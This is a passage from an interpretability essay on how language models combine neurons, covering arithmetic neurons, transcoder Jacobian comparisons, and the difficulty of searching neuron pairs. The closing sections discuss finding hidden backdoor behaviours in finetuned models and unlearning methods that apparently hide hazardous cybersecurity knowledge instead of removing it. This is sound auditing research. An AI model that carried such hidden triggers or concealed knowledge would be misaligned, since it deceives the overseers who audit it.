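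The team's other case study is closer to that. To name the capital of a given city's state, a model has to get from the city to the state and then to the capital. Arora and colleagues found small sets of neurons for individual steps, such as city to state, and changed the model's answer by steering them. The concept "this state" therefore has a causal role, and they could control it through a few neurons together.

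Tigges and colleagues define a neuron's modes through interactions of this kind. For the neuron with a Colorado mode and a rare tornado mode, this implies that switching off whatever supplies the storm context should make later neurons respond to a "tornado" firing as they do to a "Colorado" one. If it didn't, the two modes would have different causes, but the model would not use them differently.

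### Numbers as combinations of neurons

Arithmetic is perhaps the best example of a language model combining neurons that are individually ambiguous. Feucht and others traced addition in Llama-3.1-8B to 28 neurons in layer 18, whose responses to numbers repeat at regular intervals. A neuron with an interval of five, for example, would respond to 2, 7, 12, 17 and so on, so it couldn't by itself distinguish a last digit of 2 from a last digit of 7. If a second neuron that responds to even numbers also fired, the last digit would have to be 2.

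Shabalin and Piotrowski found transcoder features that closely match these neurons. When they removed what those features contribute, the model's accuracy at addition dropped from 94.3% to 30.6%. Other features that wrote to the same part of the stream matched the neurons less well, and none had a strong causal effect.

The model depends on these neurons, and their periods suggest that it uses them together. But each neuron may have a single meaning, such as "two more than a multiple of five". As with the days of the week, the combination makes a general meaning more specific rather than choosing between unrelated meanings.

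### The Jacobian comparison

If a learned feature that combines several neurons corresponds to something the model computes, it should help reproduce how the layer responds to small changes in its input. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this with the Jacobian, a table of how much each number in a layer's output changes when each number in its input changes slightly.

A transcoder feature with input direction $\mathbf{e}_i$ and write direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ contributes $s_i\,\mathbf{d}_i\mathbf{e}_i^{\top}$ to the transcoder's Jacobian, where $s_i$ is the slope of its activation at that token. The sum over all features is the full table $J_T$. Its alignment with the table for the real layer, $J_M$, is

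$$\frac{\langle J_T,J_M\rangle}{\lVert J_T\rVert\,\lVert J_M\rVert},$$

which is the cosine similarity of the two tables when one reads each as a long list of numbers.

For layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the alignment of the whole transcoder was about 0.3. The features that closely match single neurons reached the same figure on their own, while all the other features together reached only about 0.05. Results were similar in other layers, and in late layers the strongest neurons alone, without any training, matched or exceeded the full transcoder.

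This counts against many learned multi-neuron features, but the comparison is slightly unfair to them. Suppose four neurons fire together with equal slopes, and that their input directions are perpendicular to one another, as are their write directions. The layer's Jacobian is then

$$\sum_{i=1}^{4}\mathbf{d}_i\mathbf{e}_i^{\top}.$$

A single feature for the combination would respond to the sum of the inputs and write the sum of the outputs. Its contribution would include terms like $\mathbf{d}_1\mathbf{e}_2^{\top}$, which wrongly imply that changing the second neuron's input affects what the first neuron writes. Neurons in a layer work in parallel. For a combination of $k$ neurons, the alignment is $1/\sqrt{k}$, even if the combination is exactly the right concept. With four neurons the alignment is 0.5, whereas four separate neuron features would score 1.

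But this effect is too small to explain the result if each feature combines only a few neurons. By this rough calculation, a feature would have to combine about 36 neurons before its alignment fell to a sixth of theirs, the observed ratio. So either most of the other features combine many neurons, or they don't correspond to anything the layer computes.

Even the neuron-like features, with an alignment of 0.3, capture only about 9% of the squared size of the layer's Jacobian (0.3² = 0.09). The test also covers only very small changes, and Shabalin and Piotrowski acknowledge that they did not test how well the transcoder's response matches the layer's under interventions. They are unsure how far the model really represents the more specific concepts that transcoders find, including "red", and they doubt that training a dictionary on a single layer can resolve superposition among its neurons.

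This is evidence about transcoders more than about co-activation. The model could use "red" as the sum of several neurons' outputs, as with A and B above, without any single component computing "red". The Jacobian would then show separate neurons, and the combination would affect only the layers that read the sum.

### The objection from combinations

In Neel Nanda's example in Hindustan Times, neurons for pointed objects and socks seem harmless by themselves but together serve a plan to take over the world. Under the co-activation hypothesis, the neurons that fire with a given neuron select one of the meanings it already has. Nanda's example is more worrying because the combination has a function that neither neuron has alone.

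The number of combinations makes this hard to rule out. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, which form about 47 billion pairs and 4.8 quadrillion sets of three. But testing every neuron alone is already feasible. The *Neuron Persona Library* reports the results of pushing each of a model's 442,368 neurons up and then down while asking the model who it was. About 4% of the replies (34,220 of 884,736) gave an identity other than an AI. Testing all pairs in both directions would take 442,367 times as many replies, so if the original test took a day, this one would take about 1,200 years.

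Researchers have tested few of the possible neuron pairs. Breen's *Who does Talkie say it is?* examined the same question in a model trained only on text from before 1931. An expanded search tried 813 pairs of the model's 547,840 neurons, or about one in every 185 million possible pairs.

Examining only the pairs of neurons that fire together in practice may exclude most pairs, but this helps less as models grow. According to inneratom-ai's measurements, the largest Gemma 3 model needs about 20 times as many neurons at each token as the smallest. The number of pairs among these neurons is therefore about 420 times as large, or roughly 41 billion at a single token.

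A better reply is that a combination has a new function only if something later in the network reads it. Write vectors add, so any interaction has to arise in a later nonlinear step. Cammarata rejected the old example of a car feature hidden among dog neurons because nothing reads the combination. The weights show which later neurons are well placed to read a given pair. For each gated neuron, one could take the ten earlier neurons that most affect its gate and the ten that most affect its second value, which gives 100 pairs to check. For a model with 300,000 neurons, that is 30 million pairs instead of 45 billion. Such a search would miss interactions that involve many weak contributions, several steps or information that attention brings from other tokens, and a plan to take over the world might well involve all three.

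The search is much easier for a known behaviour. A circuit of 200 neurons has only 19,900 pairs, and researchers could measure the interaction in every pair. They could also look for groups that recur across many prompts, as Shilov and colleagues did. But both approaches require the behaviour to occur, and Nanda worries about behaviour that nobody has seen yet.

Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a finetuned model with the same neuron before finetuning. They studied models deliberately trained to have a flaw, such as a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off), and found that the neurons helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours. If finetuning noticeably changed 1,000 neurons, they would form about 500,000 pairs, a manageable number. But comparing the two versions would miss a dangerous combination that was already present before finetuning.

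Their work on unlearning, in which developers train a model to lose hazardous knowledge, gives a realistic example of why combinations matter. They tested public models trained to unlearn hazardous cybersecurity knowledge and found that most of the methods appear to hide the knowledge through mechanisms that resemble backdoors, instead of removing it. Neurons that carry a hazardous fact could therefore look much the same before and after unlearning, while activity elsewhere in the network determines whether the model can use the fact.
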